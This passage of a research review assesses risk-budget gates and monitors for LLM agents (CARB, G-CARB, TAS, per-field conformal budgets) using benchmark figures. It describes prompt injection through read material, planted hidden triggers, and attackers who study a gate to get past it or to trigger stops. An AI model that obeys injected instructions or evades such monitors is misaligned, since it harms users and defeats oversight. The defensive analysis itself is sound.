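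But giving the scorer the whole history can cause false alarms. The scorer adds up fixed weights, including 0.25 for sending something outside and 0.52 if private data has a traceable path to the proposed call. An earlier private record adds 0.10 even when it is unrelated, and sending something outside after reading that record adds another 0.16. An unrelated certificate can therefore push a harmless email over the threshold.

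The graph-based version, G-CARB, links records that share identifiers or exact text. If a path of links runs from private data to the proposed call, the scorer receives only the records on that path. Otherwise, it receives the call and the earlier records linked to the call. In both cases, the harm count covers everything the agent did.

In purpose-built tests with 80 leaks and 240 similar harmless runs, G-CARB stopped every leak and no harmless run. A scorer with the full history also stopped a third of the harmless runs, and one with random records stopped two thirds. G-CARB missed every leak when the researchers removed both the identifiers and the exact matching text but kept the same threshold.

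### Results on AgentDojo

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do ordinary office tasks while some of the material they read contains an attacker's instructions. Yu and colleagues recorded 984 runs with each of two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3's caused a listed harm. The researchers randomly split each model's runs 200 times, each time using 492 to set the threshold and the other 492 to test it.

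Controlling harm per step often failed to reduce the share of harmful runs. With limits of 5% and 10%, the share for Qwen2.5 stayed at 13.3%. For Qwen3, it fell to 15.4% with the 5% limit but stayed at 22.5% with the 10% limit. The comparison is imperfect because the per-step gate also had access to only the proposed call.

The methods that controlled harm per run met their budgets on average. For most budgets, G-CARB did better than showing the scorer the full history. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% budget, it stopped 16 percentage points fewer runs and completed 10 points more tasks. But a random selection of the same number of records did about as well, so the gain on these tasks came from showing the scorer fewer records, with no sign that the links mattered. The table gives results for the random selection.

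| Model and budget | Harmful runs | Runs stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no gate | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3, 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

The strict budgets stopped almost every run. Even for Qwen2.5 at 5%, only about one stop in five prevented a listed harm.

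A gate that ignored the scores and refused to start a random share of runs would have to refuse 74% of them to get Qwen2.5's harm down to 3.5%, and the agent would complete about 11.5% of its tasks. With the real gate, the agent completed 16.8%. At the 10% budget, the real gate was barely ahead of random refusal, with 26.1% of tasks completed against 25.2%. At the 2.5% budget it was far behind, with 0.8% against about 7%. The guarantee holds for any scorer, even a useless one, but this scorer isn't good enough to make strict budgets practical.

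A program detects harms with fixed rules, and nobody has independently checked its results either. The 5% limit therefore applies only to the harms the program records, and the program may miss a leak if its rules don't cover the wording.

### Charging each step to a shared budget

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a system that gives an agent a risk budget of 20 for the whole run and deducts an amount for each step. Its basic rules deduct 0.4 for a low-risk step that only reads data, and can deduct about 39 for sending something to an outside address. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also scores each step and adjusts the deduction.

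Before a step, TAS checks for tail risk, meaning outcomes that are unlikely but very costly. It samples 200 possible outputs from the agent's model, estimates the cost of each, and averages the 11 highest costs, giving slightly more weight to the worst. If 189 outcomes cost 0.5 and 11 cost 24, the ordinary average is 1.8 but the tail average is 24. With 20 left in the budget, a check on the ordinary average would allow the step, but TAS rejects it. The agent can then try another action. After repeated rejections, for example three, TAS ends the run with a safe reply.

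The table gives the average success rate of attacks on four models in the Agent Security Bench benchmark. The middle column shows the lowest average among the rival defences, which mostly reword or rearrange the agent's input.

| How the attack enters | No defence | Best rival | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the request to the agent | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Through material the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
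| Through a hidden trigger planted in advance | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

TAS did this without reducing the agents' performance when there was no attack. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than with no defence. Many attacks in the first benchmark still succeeded, however. For attacks through material the agent reads, the paper's text reports an average reduction of 70%, but its tables imply about 40%.

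It's harder to tell which part of TAS produced the gains. With GPT-5.2 and attacks through the request, the attack success rate was 48.4% with the full system, 77.8% with an ordinary average in place of the tail average, and 81.3% without the shared budget. But the rate was only 69.8% with no defence. A partial defence should not do worse than none, so something else probably differed between these tests.

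TAS has no guarantee like CARB's. Its costs are estimates, and so are the outcomes it samples, which come from a language model and not from the tools themselves. Pan and colleagues chose the budget of 20 because it worked well in their tests, and it doesn't correspond to any probability of harm. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal, which a real defender wouldn't know. If Pan and colleagues filled it in for their experiments, the results are too favourable.

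The 36.7% false positive rate reported for TAS on AgentDojo doesn't show how often it stops the agent needlessly, because the rate equals the share of tasks the agent didn't complete. An agent with no defence scores 43.3% on the same measure. TAS also needs 2.34 times as much computation as an unprotected agent, mostly for sampling.

Engineers could try to make the budget meaningful by calibrating it on recorded runs, as CARB does with its threshold. But TAS lets the agent try something else after a rejection, and a recording can't show what the agent would have tried. Engineers would therefore need new runs for every budget they wanted to test, and a larger budget might not always mean more harm.

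### Separate budgets for recipients, credentials and text

Averaging across the fields of a single tool call can also hide harm. In an email, for example, material from the web may reasonably affect the body but should never decide the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each kind of field its own risk budget and threshold.

If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, a limit of α on the average violation rate allows a rate as high as α/p for that kind. Fields that set an action's destination made up about 12% of the fields in the study's data, so an overall limit of 1% could permit violations in about 8% of them. In one test on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, only 2.9% of all fields were violated, but the gate let through every attacked destination field.

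With separate budgets, violations of destination fields stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models, below the 1% limit, but the agents did much less useful work. The table uses recorded runs to compare the method with a fixed threshold modelled on another defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
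| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Separate budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

Replacing a suspicious value with a trusted one, instead of rejecting the call, raised task completion to 25.2% with separate budgets and 32.3% with the fixed threshold. On these figures, the fixed threshold would be the better choice for many users.

The case for separate budgets is stronger when conditions change. In eight tests with new models or attacks and a limit of 2%, separate budgets stayed within the limit every time, while the fixed threshold did so in 61% of cases on average. Most of this advantage came from treating each kind of field separately. Fixed thresholds for each kind, without the conformal formula, did just as well until the researchers recalibrated on the new conditions.

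The method can't support a risk budget below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration fields, which is a problem for rare fields. The calibration sets contained at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, too few for a limit below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with destinations and commands, so the formal 1% limit applies to the group, not to credentials alone.

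### Limiting wrong answers instead of harm

A risk budget can also limit wrong answers. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train a controller to divide questions between a cheap model and an expensive one. The cheap model answers, the expensive one checks the answer and may correct it, and the controller either accepts an answer or asks for another round. As in p-Sulu, the aim is to minimise cost within a limit on failure. The controller may return several answers, and a failure counts towards the limit only if the right answer was available but not returned.

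On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the method met its 90% target at a total cost of 6.6 cents for the test questions, compared with 7.5 and 7.8 cents for its closest rivals. Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% over other methods. Questions for which neither model ever finds the right answer also count as successes in the 90% figure. The controller returned an average of 2.35 answers per question, so the user often still had to choose between them.

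*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a chance constraint to the answers a model gives to one question. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and always states 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, because every answer has the same score. Mohandas's method samples and checks answers until it can show that the error rate is above or below the limit, and it gives no answer unless it can show that the rate is low enough.

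This works only if a program can check the answers, and it takes many samples. By the paper's bound, certifying a limit of 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 answers without an error. An agent can generate that many draft answers, but it can't test the safety of sending an email this way, because each trial would send a real email.

### What carries over from physical planning

The p-Sulu planner and CARB both limit the total risk of a task, an approach that transfers well to language-model agents. They differ mainly in how they get their probabilities. The planner uses equations of motion, so it can calculate the risk of a path that no vehicle has flown. CARB has no such equations and relies on how often past runs went wrong. Engineers therefore have to record new runs when the agent gets a new tool.

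An agent also can't allocate risk in advance as p-Sulu does, because it usually doesn't know its later steps. TAS counts each step against the budget as it comes, so an agent could use most of its budget on a minor early step and then have to stop before an important one.

The obstacles p-Sulu must avoid are on its map, but someone has to list the harms an agent must avoid. Yu and colleagues list five kinds, covering private data, payments, irreversible actions, messages and security events. Nothing limits the risk of a harm outside the list. If the program fails to detect a listed harm, the recorded runs look safer than they were, and the formula picks a looser threshold.

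Attackers can study a gate and look for ways past it, whereas wind doesn't change in response to the planner. Rahman and colleagues give a general bound for this kind of shift. If the risk budget is α and the new conditions differ from the old by a total variation distance of d, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than d, the expected loss is at most α + d. Engineers seldom know d, but if it were 0.1, a budget of 1% would give a bound of 11%.

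In one test, the wrong values no longer appeared word for word in the material the agent had read. The fixed threshold then let through violations in 60% of destination fields in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate budgets reduced the average violation rate to 0.04%, but the gate blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

Attackers also decide how often to attack. If only 1% of the recorded runs contain an attack, and nothing else causes harm, a gate that never stops anything meets a 1% risk budget. If attacks then become ten times as common, harm could reach 10% even if the type of attack stays the same. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating the gate only on runs that contain an attack, which limits the share of attacks that succeed.

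Unlike an aircraft in flight, most agents can stop, but somebody then has to finish the task. Yu and colleagues didn't study what happens after that handover. When they tried G-CARB on live runs, with a threshold set for a 5% budget, it stopped 7 of 16 runs that contained no attack. An attacker who can't get a harmful action past the gate may still be able to trigger it and halt useful work.

Asking the user to confirm a step, as CORA can, is often less disruptive than ending the run, but it would complicate CARB's guarantee. The replay is valid only if the gate does nothing until it stops the run, because a warning or a question can change what the agent does next. Engineers who want a gate that warns or asks questions have to calibrate it on runs in which the agent has already dealt with those interventions.
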